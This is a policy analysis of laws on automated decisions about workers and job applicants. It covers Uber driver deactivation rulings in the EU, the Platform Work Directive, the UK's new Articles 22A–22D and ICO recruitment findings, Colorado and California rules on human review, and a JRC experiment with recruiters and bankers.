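In the Amsterdam appeals, drivers won a right to information, including the factors behind a decision and their weights, but did not get their accounts back. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply with the order to provide information in the cases of two drivers, from Portugal and the United Kingdom. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties and €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The daily penalty comes to about €1.5 million a year, which a company of Uber's size can afford.

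Earlier, in 2021, an Amsterdam court had ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers. IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says* reports that Uber said it had not known about the case and called the ruling a default judgment, "automatic and not considered". Because Uber hadn't defended itself, the judgment is a poor guide to what counts as meaningful review.

A French human rights group complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, and the Dutch data protection authority took the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In August 2026 the authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automated decisions between 2018 and 2022 and for telling drivers too little about them. The fine is more than 1,400 times the penalties of October 2023. Uber has stopped the violations but has appealed the fine, according to the EDPB's *Dutch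 DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

CNIL, the French data protection authority, had an easier question to answer than the appeal court. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and in both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. It does not list permanent deactivations for fraud, which Uber had claimed its staff investigated, so the fine gives little guidance on how good a human review must be.

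Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first. That takes little beyond staff time when a driver has low ratings, but when Uber suspects fraud, the delay could also let the fraud continue. There is a reasonable case for blocking drivers suspected of fraud immediately and reviewing the decision promptly, but under Article 22 Uber would need an exception to block them automatically.

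Fines go to the state, so drivers who want compensation still have to sue. WIE International, a Dutch foundation, has brought a collective action for all drivers who have completed at least one Uber ride since December 2020 in any of seven countries, so drivers don't each need to discover that an algorithm harmed them and find a lawyer. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, alleges that Uber's automated pay-setting and ride allocation breach Article 22. Economists hired by the foundation estimate that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset came to earn less per hour, losing €7,508 a year on average. These are a claimant's preliminary figures, and no court has tested them. The ride data behind them came from access requests, which shows that a right to information can help people other than the person who exercises it.

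The action also raises a problem that the dismissal cases didn't, because nobody could review each fare and ride offer before the app sends it out. If the court agrees that these are automated decisions with significant effects, a team like the one in Kraków won't be enough, and Uber will have to rely on an exception or change how it sets pay and allocates work.

### A rule that a person must decide

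The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, goes further for people who find work through apps. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, including for self-employed drivers. Unlike Article 22, this rule has no exception for consent or for decisions necessary to a contract, so a platform could not avoid it by adding a clause to its terms. The rule also prohibits immediate automatic blocks for suspected fraud.

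The Directive also requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline staff for overriding a system. A platform that suspends a worker's account must give the worker written reasons. The worker can request a review and expect a reply within two weeks.

The Directive's right to an explanation also covers decisions that an automated system only supports. Under the GDPR, Uber could try to avoid explaining its system's logic by showing that its risk team had made the decision. That argument would not help under the Directive, so Uber has less reason to exaggerate the team's role. Staff could still rubber-stamp suspensions, but an inspector could at least examine staffing levels, training and whether staff had the power to override the system.

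EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass the national laws that put the Platform Work Directive into effect. In August, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) described progress across the EU as slow. The Czech draft law's main provisions were due to take effect on 1 January 2027, a month late. Germany had not published a draft by 28 September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), although the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had asked for a bill three days earlier. It is unclear which countries met the deadline. Where a country missed it, drivers generally can't rely on the Directive against a private company and must use Article 22 instead.

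### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending Article 22 in a Digital Omnibus bill, separate from the one that postponed the AI Act's duties. The proposal would rephrase the article as a list of conditions under which companies may make solely automated decisions. It would also clarify that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even when a person could have made the decision. An online bank could then more easily refuse loans automatically, because it wouldn't have to show that its staff couldn't have made the decisions.

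Supporters see this as a useful clarification. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The practical risk is that more people would get a human review only if they asked for one after being refused.

National governments seem unconvinced by the proposal. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council of the EU, where those governments negotiate, dropped the change from its first compromise draft. In April 2026 the Council was discussing a second draft. The change can become law only if the Council and the European Parliament both agree. The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it.

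## Recruitment software in the United Kingdom

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the United Kingdom's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now let software make most decisions about people by itself if they have safeguards in place. The change matters a good deal in recruitment, where employers often receive more applications than their staff can read.

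### From prohibition to permission

An employer that lets software reject applicants no longer has to rely on one of the three exceptions in the old article, unless it uses especially sensitive data. The new safeguards took effect on 5 February 2026 (Huq, 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*).

A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, explains in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), that profiling is often so complex that a reviewer struggles to explain or challenge the result. The word "meaningful" is new to the article, but the ICO's guidance had long required human involvement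 to be more than a token gesture, so the test is much the same as before. The main change is in what happens when a decision is solely automated.

If a solely automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell them about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The old article attached similar rights only to some of its exceptions. The Article 22C rights are now most people's main protection, and they help mostly after the software has decided.

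The stricter approach still applies to special category data, which includes information about health, ethnicity and religion. Software may use such data to make a significant decision by itself in only two situations. The first is when the decision rests entirely on data the person has explicitly agreed to let the organisation use. The second is when the decision is necessary for a contract, or the law requires or authorises it, and there is also a substantial public interest. Most employers would struggle to meet either condition. The ICO's *Key findings* on recruitment describe consent as unlikely to be an appropriate basis in most hiring, presumably because someone who wants a job can't easily refuse. An ordinary company's wish to screen out applicants faster also seems unlikely to count as a substantial public interest.

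Article 22D lets ministers specify, with Parliament's approval, which cases do or don't count as meaningful human involvement. A future government could therefore decide whether a glance at a dashboard is enough without passing another act. The Act sets a lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so a decision would not count as entirely automated if an officer could have intervened but never looked at it.

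### What employers called decision support

Between March 2025 and January 2026, more than 30 employers volunteered to tell the ICO how they used automation in hiring. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, concludes that many employers using such automation are probably making solely automated decisions.

Employers mostly used the tools early in hiring, before a candidate met anyone. Some tools scored CVs, written answers or interview transcripts. Others assessed candidates through games and psychometric tests, or predicted their personality from their language and tone in video interviews. Employers used them mainly for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate roles, where CVs tend to be short. One company received about 10,000 applications a year for 100 places. Employers told the ICO that automation had shortened hiring times and improved staff retention.

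Most of the employers described this as decision support. Hiring managers looked at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and chose who went through to the next stage. But *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's study, reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In one case study, a tool rated candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but he prioritised the green candidates, may have read some of the amber ones, and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button.

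The ICO thus applies the test to each decision separately. The same manager can be meaningfully involved in one candidate's application and rubber-stamp the software's recommendation on the next. In this case, the unsuccessful candidates were the ones nobody properly considered. An employer that works this way is unlikely to discover its mistakes, just as a bank is unlikely to discover that it wrongly refused a loan.

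The ICO accepts that these tools exist to reduce human labour, and found that this purpose conflicts most noticeably with meaningful human involvement when employers reject applicants. Spending three minutes on each of 10,000 applications would take a recruiter 500 hours, and a company that could spare that much time would have less reason to buy the tool.

Some automatic rejections fall outside the rules. Employers used yes-or-no "kill questions" to filter out candidates without the right to work in the UK or a required qualification. The ICO considers that the software makes no decision here, because it applies a fixed rule without evaluating anyone. Yet the ICO also holds that people who design a scoring model are not meaningfully involved in the decisions it produces, since they do their work long before anyone applies. The distinction makes sense for a legal requirement such as the right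 to work. It makes less sense when the employer could do without the "required" skill, because a candidate who clicks the wrong answer has no right under Article 22C to ask for human intervention.

The ICO did not audit or formally investigate the employers, and it does not name them. It examined their processes rather than the outcomes, so the study identifies possible harms without showing that anyone was wrongly denied a job. The employers also volunteered, and companies that expected criticism had good reason not to, so practice elsewhere could be worse.

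Other figures leave it unclear how common the problem is. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 human resources and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% automated rejections entirely. But the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a 2024 government survey in which only 1% of businesses handling digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported making solely automated decisions. The two surveys covered different groups. The impact assessment suggests that the true figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. The recruitment study gives a reason to doubt this, since an employer that wrongly considers its tool decision support would report that it makes no solely automated decisions.

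### Two ways to comply

The ICO lets employers either ensure meaningful human involvement in every decision about every candidate or accept that the decisions are solely automated and provide the required safeguards.

An employer that chooses human involvement needs reviewers who have the authority to change the result, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. They must review each decision before it takes effect, and the employer should record how they were involved. Under the draft guidance, spot checks are not a substitute, because decisions that nobody checks remain solely automated. Sampling can still help an employer find out whether its tool is faulty. The ICO's criteria don't specify how much time a reviewer needs for each case, although time is the main difficulty for a manager with 10,000 applications.

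Safeguards will usually cost less, because the employer pays for a human review only when a candidate asks for one. Many of the employers in the study already had procedures for contesting a rejection, which the ICO calls a good basis to build on. But most of the privacy notices it reviewed were too general for candidates to learn from them how the employer was using their data. Many employers didn't mention solely automated decisions because they didn't think they were making any. Candidates who assume that a recruiter read their answers have little reason to ask for a human review.

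The ICO also wants developers to reconsider how they design and market these tools. It had noted in an earlier audit that many developers did not intend their scores to be used to decide who was rejected.

The ICO commissioned focus groups with 33 recent job applicants to find out what job seekers would accept. Revealing Reality's *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* (2025) reports that some saw benefits in using software for early filtering, but had significant concerns about its use in assessments and final decisions. All participants reacted strongly against full automation. They generally believed that people make better hiring decisions, though their reasons were often unclear. Some initially thought that software might be fairer than a biased recruiter.

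Such a small sample can't measure public opinion. The researchers also weighted it towards people from poorer backgrounds and marginalised groups, and selected one of the four groups for its negative views. Many participants were still looking for work after several rejections. A broader survey cited in the ICO's impact assessment points in a similar direction, with 91% of British adults concerned about computers making important decisions without human input.

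The focus groups' distinction between early filtering and final decisions is not always clear, because filtering is the final decision for any candidate the software rejects. Participants also tended to assume that either a person or a machine decides, and didn't at first consider that the two might work together. They were therefore not thinking of the arrangement the ICO found most troubling, in which a manager approves a score without reading the answers behind it.

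### Unfinished guidance and little sign of enforcement

The ICO opened a consultation on its draft guidance in March 2026. On 13 November, its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO is also preparing a statutory code of practice, which it will have to take into account when it enforces the law. It was collecting evidence for that code until 20 November (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). Employers have therefore worked under the new articles for ten months without final guidance.

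The law firm DLA Piper (2026) read the recruitment study as a strong signal that enforcement might follow. The ICO does not appear to have fined any employer or issued a formal order over the study's findings. That is understandable because the guidance is still in draft and employers might stop volunteering information if the ICO used it to punish them. But candidates also can't count on the ICO to take up individual cases. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that in June critics threatened the ICO with legal action and accused it of ignoring thousands of complaints.

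### Flexibility and its critics

The case for the new law is that it lets organisations use automation more freely, making their work faster and more consistent. The ICO's impact assessment says the reform brings "greater flexibility" and cites surveys suggesting that regulation holds companies back. In one, 34% of larger British firms named regulatory compliance as a top barrier to adopting AI. In another, 37% of business leaders had no plans to use AI at work, largely because the rules were unclear. The second figure supports clarifying the rules more than loosening them, and employers are still waiting for clear rules.

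Parliament's cross-party Joint Committee on Human Rights took a much less favourable view of British law in September 2026. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), acknowledges that the government has reduced some risks, especially to national security, but describes the government's approach as focused on growth. The committee found the law "patchy and confused" and concluded that people harmed by AI may have no way to obtain redress, partly because they often don't know it was used. It also objected that powerful developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, though these organisations are often less able to identify the risks.

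The committee asked for a dedicated AI bill and a single AI regulator. Its main proposals, set out in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026), would require approval before anyone could supply or use a high-risk system, and would require every company in the supply chain to look for and address risks. Organisations would also have to say when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people, and explain what they use it for.

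For recruitment, this would move some of the burden from employers to software developers. Article 22C places its duties on the organisation responsible for the decision, usually the employer. A developer that sells the same scoring tool to 200 employers is better placed than any one of them to test it for bias, so the committee has a good argument for giving developers duties too. Prior approval is harder to assess, because it could keep a bad tool off the market but, like any test before sale, would show little about how busy managers use the tool.

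The committee considers protection compatible with growth and would put lighter duties on low-risk uses. The government had two months to respond. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* states that the deadline passed with no commitments. The group gave evidence to the inquiry and is campaigning for new legislation.

### When AI only advises

Article 22C doesn't apply if someone was meaningfully involved in the decision, even if AI strongly influenced it. Suppose a council officer reads a housing application carefully but gives great weight to a risk score. If the score is unreliable, his careful reading may not prevent a wrong decision, and the applicant has none of the article's four safeguards.

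Huq argues that judges can partly fill this gap for public authorities with a duty developed in a 1970s dispute about schools. A newly elected council in Tameside, in northern England, had decided to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability. Teachers were threatening not to cooperate, so the education secretary doubted that the council could select the pupils in time and ordered it to go ahead with an earlier plan for non-selective schools. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister had not informed himself adequately, because he had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

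If an AI system materially influences a decision, the *Tameside* duty would require the authority to make reasonable inquiries into whether the system is reliable and suitable for the purpose, as well as into the facts of the individual case. The extent of those inquiries would depend on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the output. The law firm Browne Jacobson likewise warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain the source and quality of its key inputs.

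But courts apply the duty leniently. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that the authority primarily decides what to investigate. A court will step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is sufficient for AI, and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is sufficient, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more a rational decision depends on the system's reliability, and the more the authority must do to meet the same test. A 2019 immigration case lends his view some support, as the Court of Appeal held that relevant information matters more when an authority has wider discretion.

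Huq's approach has the advantage of needing no new legislation. But an authority that had read a credible accuracy study before buying a tool would probably pass his test, even if its officers then followed every score. The *Tameside* duty is better at exposing untested systems than inattentive reviewers. It also binds only public authorities. If a supermarket's hiring manager reads an application properly and then trusts a faulty score, the rejected candidate can use neither *Tameside* nor Article 22C, and must rely on discrimination law or general data protection rules.

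## Hiring and firing rules in Colorado and California

A new Colorado law applies whenever software has a real influence on the result, so it can cover a hiring decision even when a manager has properly read the application. California's new privacy regulations apply only where software replaces human judgment, which is closer to the British approach. Both take effect on 1 January 2027.

### How Colorado replaced its first AI law

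In May 2024, the Colorado General Assembly passed a broad AI law, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), covering "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made an important decision about a person or were "a substantial factor" in making it. The law drew heavily on the EU's AI Act, and its exemptions for narrow procedural tasks and for software that detects departures from earlier decisions closely resemble the EU's. Companies would have had to run risk-management programmes, assess the impact of their systems and take reasonable care, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

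The law never took effect. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, and on 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to stop it, according to AI CERTs' *Colorado's SB 26-189 Sparks Major ADMT Regulatory Shift*. A federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April. Legislators then replaced the whole law in about two weeks. The Colorado General Assembly's page for the new bill, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), shows that the Senate passed it 34 to 1, the House passed it 57 to 6, and the governor signed it on 14 May.

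The replacement, SB 26-189, drops the risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care. Companies must instead tell people when software influences an important decision about them, explain adverse decisions and offer a human review. Providers must give deployers instructions for use and human review, and a list of known limitations. The new law therefore does less to prevent the use of bad tools and relies more on the people they harm to challenge the results.

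Colorado's law covers decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. Hospitals and insurers are largely exempt in their main business, but not when they hire staff.

### When a score counts as influence

The duties in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* apply when a system's output "materially influences" a decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people. The law doesn't cover clerical uses, or software that only summarises or organises applications for a person to read, provided the software doesn't produce a score or other inference that influences the result.

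The second part of this definition is hard to prove. Suppose a hiring manager rejects a candidate whom the software scored at 41 out of 100. She might have rejected him anyway. She may not know how much the score influenced her, and the candidate is even less likely to find out.

The legislature let the state's attorney general deal with this problem by writing presumptions into the rules. His office published a draft in August 2026 and asked the public to help it choose between two tests of influence, as Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* reports. The office adopted the rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text, under which a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person is "presumed to Materially Influence"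 a decision if the deployer reviews it before or while deciding.

Once the manager has seen the score, then, the employer has to show that it made no material difference. The rules list evidence that can help:

- the person deciding independently reviewed substantial information other than the system's output
- they had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- they had the authority to conduct their own review
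- they had expertise in the subject
- the employer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output

The rules also give a hiring example in which a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies because she saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. The employer can't rebut it if she hires the first person on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

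The presumption only determines whether the Act's duties apply. An employer that rebuts it doesn't have to give the candidate an explanation or review under the Act. Failing to rebut it doesn't necessarily mean that the employer discriminated or broke any rule.

The list includes time, which neither the EU's AI Act nor the ICO's criteria expressly require. Colorado's rules also put the burden of proof on every employer from the start, whereas the Amsterdam appeal court put it on Uber in a particular dispute, after years of litigation. Employers will need records of what their managers read and how long they had, and few seem to keep them. Companies measured how fast recruiters worked, but Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, can't remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they reached a decision.

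Evidence that an employer overrode the software's advice is harder to interpret. It shows that overriding was possible, but an attentive manager with an accurate tool will rarely have reason to disagree with it, and an employer that wants to look independent could arrange a few overrides. *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, makes the related and correct objection that a decision may match the output without being caused by it. The rules allow for this by accepting other evidence, but only the employer is in a position to collect it.

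### What a rejected candidate can ask for

Before using a covered system, an employer must give notice, which can be a prominent public statement. Within 30 days of rejecting a candidate, the employer must describe the decision and the software's part in it in plain language, and explain the candidate's rights. If the candidate asks for more information, the employer has 15 days to answer under the adopted rules. The Act entitles the candidate to the name of the system and its developer, and to the types and sources of personal data used, as far as the developer has supplied this information.

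These explanations help more when they are specific. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would not have let an employer say only that a rejection followed its "internal standards or policies". The employer would also have had to disclose any score that was one of the main reasons for the rejection. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord who doubles a tenant's deposit must tell her that she scored 82 out of 100 for likely property damage, based on her rental history and credit score, so she can at least check whether the rental history is hers.

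A rejected candidate can also have incorrect facts corrected, such as the dates of an old job. This right doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores.

The employer must confirm a candidate's request for human review within 10 days and finish the review within 45. The reviewer must be trained to review the decision and have the authority to override it. They must also have enough information to understand the system's intended use, its limitations and the main factors behind its output. They must consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output". Under the adopted text, AI "may not assist" in the review. This keeps a reviewer from putting the application through a second system and copying the answer, but it makes each review more expensive.

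The Act requires a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A large employer with hundreds of review requests might try to use that exception, but a small firm with one disputed rejection would struggle to do so.

Timing is a bigger problem for job applicants than for dismissed employees. If the employer takes its full 30 days to send the explanation, and the candidate asks for a review that same day, the result could arrive 75 days after the rejection. By then the employer may well have hired someone else, and the Act doesn't require it to hold the job open. A dismissed employee has more to gain from a late review because the reviewer could still reverse the dismissal.

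### California's higher threshold

California's regulations add detail to the state's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, and apply to fewer systems than Colorado's rules do. In *A view from DC*, a comparison of the two states, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains that software must "substantially replace" human decision-making to be covered. It does so when a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement.

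To count as human involvement in California, a reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and be able to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The manager in Colorado's example, who interviews everyone and studies their work, would meet this test, so California's regulations would not cover her decisions even if the scores strongly influenced her. In Colorado, the same decisions are covered until the employer proves otherwise.

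California's test for human involvement is reasonably demanding as written. It requires knowledge, analysis and authority, so a reviewer who only clicks "reject" fails it. But it has no requirement about review time. As under Article 22 of the GDPR, an employer that passes the test avoids all the duties that depend on it.

California's regulations also exempt a company that has less than about $28 million in annual revenue, handles the personal information of fewer than 100,000 consumers or households a year, and earns no more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's Act has no such thresholds, and it also applies to nonprofits. A charity with 30 employees that buys a CV-scoring tool would have duties in Colorado and probably none in California.

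Where California's regulations do apply, people learn more before the decision. The notice must state which information affects the output, whether the output is the only factor in the decision, what role a human plays, and what happens to people who opt out. People can later ask how the system processed their information and what output it produced about them.

The business must then either let people opt out of the automated process or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. A candidate who opts out gets a different process from the start, so she doesn't have to be rejected before she can object. But the business chooses which option to offer, and many will probably prefer appeals because only people who are unhappy with the result have a reason to use them.

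Many job applicants may get neither, because the requirement doesn't apply when a business uses the system solely to assess someone's ability to do the job, provided it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A coding test for programmers easily fits this exception. Software that infers personality from a candidate's tone of voice is a much weaker fit, though its seller would presumably claim that personality predicts performance. Employers could use the exception for much of the early screening that worried the ICO in Britain.

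### Discipline and dismissal

In 2025 California's legislators also passed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have created separate rules for workers. It would have prohibited employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relied mainly on software would have needed a human reviewer to consider other evidence, such as the worker's personnel file. The bill would also have required employers to notify workers about a wide range of systems used in decisions about their jobs.

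Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October. He agreed that unregulated systems could harm workers, but objected that the bill imposed unfocused notice requirements even on businesses using harmless tools, and that it restricted employers' use of software too broadly. Because he objected mainly to the bill's scope, his veto left room for a narrower law on the decisions that matter most to workers.

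California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 in September 2026. The law covers discipline and dismissal, so it doesn't help job applicants whom software rejects.

There are good reasons to require more human judgment in dismissing an employee than in rejecting an applicant. An employee who loses her job usually loses income she already depends on. The employer also has better evidence about her, including her work, her manager's opinion and her own account of what happened. Dismissals are also far less common. A company that turns away thousands of applicants a year may dismiss a few dozen people, so it can have somebody investigate each case before the decision takes effect. The EU's Platform Work Directive is based on a similar judgment about drivers and couriers. Colorado's Act also covers dismissals, but it gives the worker a review afterwards and doesn't require a person to make the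 original decision.

### 10,000 applicants for 100 jobs

Suppose a large company receives 10,000 applications for 100 jobs and software scores every applicant. A recruiter who spends 30 seconds on each application needs about 83 hours, or two working weeks, to review them all. At five minutes each, the recruiter needs about 833 hours, or nearly 21 weeks. Whether the extra 750 hours are worth paying for depends partly on how the law treats the 9,900 rejections.

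| What the recruiter does before a rejection | Colorado | California | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the software rejects everyone below a cut-off | Covered | Covered, but the hiring exception may remove the opt-out and appeal | Covered |
| Spends 30 seconds on the score and CV | Covered, with little prospect of rebuttal | Uncertain | Probably covered |
| Spends five minutes reading the whole application | Presumed covered, but the employer may be able to rebut this | Not covered | Not covered |

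In the first case, the rejections count as automated in all three places. Colorado's Act covers the employer because a score that decides the outcome by itself also affects it. The Act's presumption for outputs that the deployer reviews is not needed here, and it would not apply because nobody reviews the scores. In the UK, the rejections are solely automated decisions with a significant effect, so the safeguards apply.

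In thirty seconds, a recruiter can see the score and skim a CV. In Colorado, the employer would have to argue that she independently reviewed substantial information and had the time reasonably necessary to do so, which is hard to believe for most jobs. In the UK, the ICO treated rejections as solely automated when a manager only glanced at low-scoring candidates. The outcome in California is the hardest to predict because the recruiter looked at something besides the score and had authority to disagree, but it is doubtful whether she analysed anything.

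A recruiter who spends five minutes on each application, understands the tool and can overrule it is meaningfully involved under the British and Californian tests. Colorado law still presumes that the score influenced her. The employer could rebut this with records of what she read and how she reached her view, though five minutes might not be enough for a senior post with a long application. An employer could avoid the presumption by hiding the scores until the recruiter has decided, but it would then get little use from them.

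Many employers will want something in between. The company could have its recruiter read the 500 highest-scoring applications for five minutes each, which would take about 42 hours. The software alone would still reject the other 9,500 applicants, and the rules in all three places would cover those rejections, however carefully she reviewed the 500.

Accepting the duties may also take less time than avoiding them. If one in twenty of the 9,900 rejected candidates asked for a human review, and each review took half an hour, the company would need about 250 hours. Reading every application for five minutes would save time only if more than about one in six rejected candidates asked for a review. The half-hour is a guess, and letters and record-keeping would take time too, but the comparison suggests that these laws will lead employers to offer more appeals without reading many more applications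 in advance. A recruiter who spent five minutes on an application with the score on the screen might also miss a bad score, and experiments would be needed to test this.

### What business groups and consumer advocates want

Businesses have complained most about how little time they have to comply. The attorney general adopted Colorado's rules 43 days before they were due to take effect. In September the American Financial Services Association warned in *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026) that lenders might have two months or less to set up human review. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups repeated the complaint at an October hearing and argued that the rules could conflict with existing laws.

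Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked that companies get at least 12 months to adapt, a grace period or staged deadlines. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" in the meantime. Crenshaw objected that this promise isn't binding, that the office hadn't defined the phrase, and that it hadn't published an estimate of compliance costs.

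These are reasonable complaints. Employers have known since May that they would need human reviewers, but they couldn't know what evidence would rebut the presumption until the attorney general decided. An official estimate would also have been useful, because the difference between a quick look and a proper reading can come to 750 hours in a single round of hiring.

The business case for a higher threshold is weaker. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objected that Colorado's test covers far more than California's. It wanted the rules to presume that general-purpose AI tools don't trigger the Act if a human retains full authority over the decision, even when that person refers to the output. A single test would simplify compliance for companies that hire in both states. But a reviewer's authority is little evidence of how they use it. A presumption like CCIA's could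 exempt employers whose managers barely look at low-scoring candidates, the applicants who most need protection.

Consumer advocates pressed for stronger rules. EPIC, a privacy group, filed comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the October hearing. But the attorney general can't close some of the biggest gaps in protection, because they are in the Act itself. He can't restore the impact assessments that the legislature dropped, remove the words "to the extent commercially reasonable" from the right to a human review, or give rejected applicants a right to sue.

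### Who can enforce the rules

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the Act's duties on notice, explanation and review. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to correct a violation if correction seems possible, but can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. An employer that ignored a request for review could therefore often avoid penalties by holding the review months late. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need two-fifths of one extra full-time employee. With so few staff, the department will probably rely on complaints and pursue a few prominent cases.

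The Act gives candidates no new right to sue an employer that ignores a request for review. A candidate who believes the software discriminated against her can still sue under existing law, and the Act clarifies who should pay by having the court divide fault between the deployer and the developer according to what each did wrong. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended or advertised. Within those limits, neither company can use a contract to shift its share of liability to the other. The parliamentary committee's complaint suggests that British law lacks a comparable safeguard.

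California's privacy agency and attorney general enforce the state's privacy regulations. As in Colorado, a rejected applicant can't sue an employer for failing to give notice or offer an appeal.

It is unclear when enforcement of Colorado's Act will begin. Staney reports that a court order in xAI's case suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules, and Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, also describes enforcement as suspended. But the court issued its order in April, before the new Act replaced the 2024 law that xAI had challenged. KPA, a workplace compliance company, concludes that this replacement made the lawsuit largely irrelevant in practice. Staney adds that the adopted rules are not yet final. Relying on the suspension would be risky for an employer, because the Act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 even if the attorney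 general cannot act on them immediately.

The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side within weeks, as part of a wider campaign against state AI laws. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that directed the department to set up a task force to challenge such laws, and the order singled out Colorado's 2024 law for criticism. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. Colorado's new Act gives the administration less to challenge because it no longer requires companies to take reasonable care against discrimination by their systems, a requirement that was a main target of the order's criticism. The remaining duties mostly concern notice, explanation and human review.

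## An experiment with 1,411 recruiters and bankers

Colorado's rules assume that a recruiter with enough time, authority and information can tell when a score is wrong. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, tested a similar assumption on recruiters and bankers. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) asked whether human decision-makers would stop a discriminatory AI system from producing discriminatory results, and whether a fairer system would lead biased people to choose more fairly.

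### How the experiment worked

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. As job applicants, they added up sets of four small numbers for five minutes. As loan applicants, they said how much they would repay if a banker lent them 100 points and the money grew to 300, though they were free to keep all of it.

The researchers used the results to train AI systems to predict which applicants would do best at each task. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score, which actually came from a questionnaire on motivation and self-confidence. A discriminatory version also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

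In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants in a pair usually differed in gender or nationality, but not both. Of these professionals, 460 chose alone, 474 saw grades from the fair AI and 477 saw grades from the discriminatory one. Those who saw grades could ignore them. The researchers told the last group that the AI took gender and nationality into account and could lead them to discriminate.

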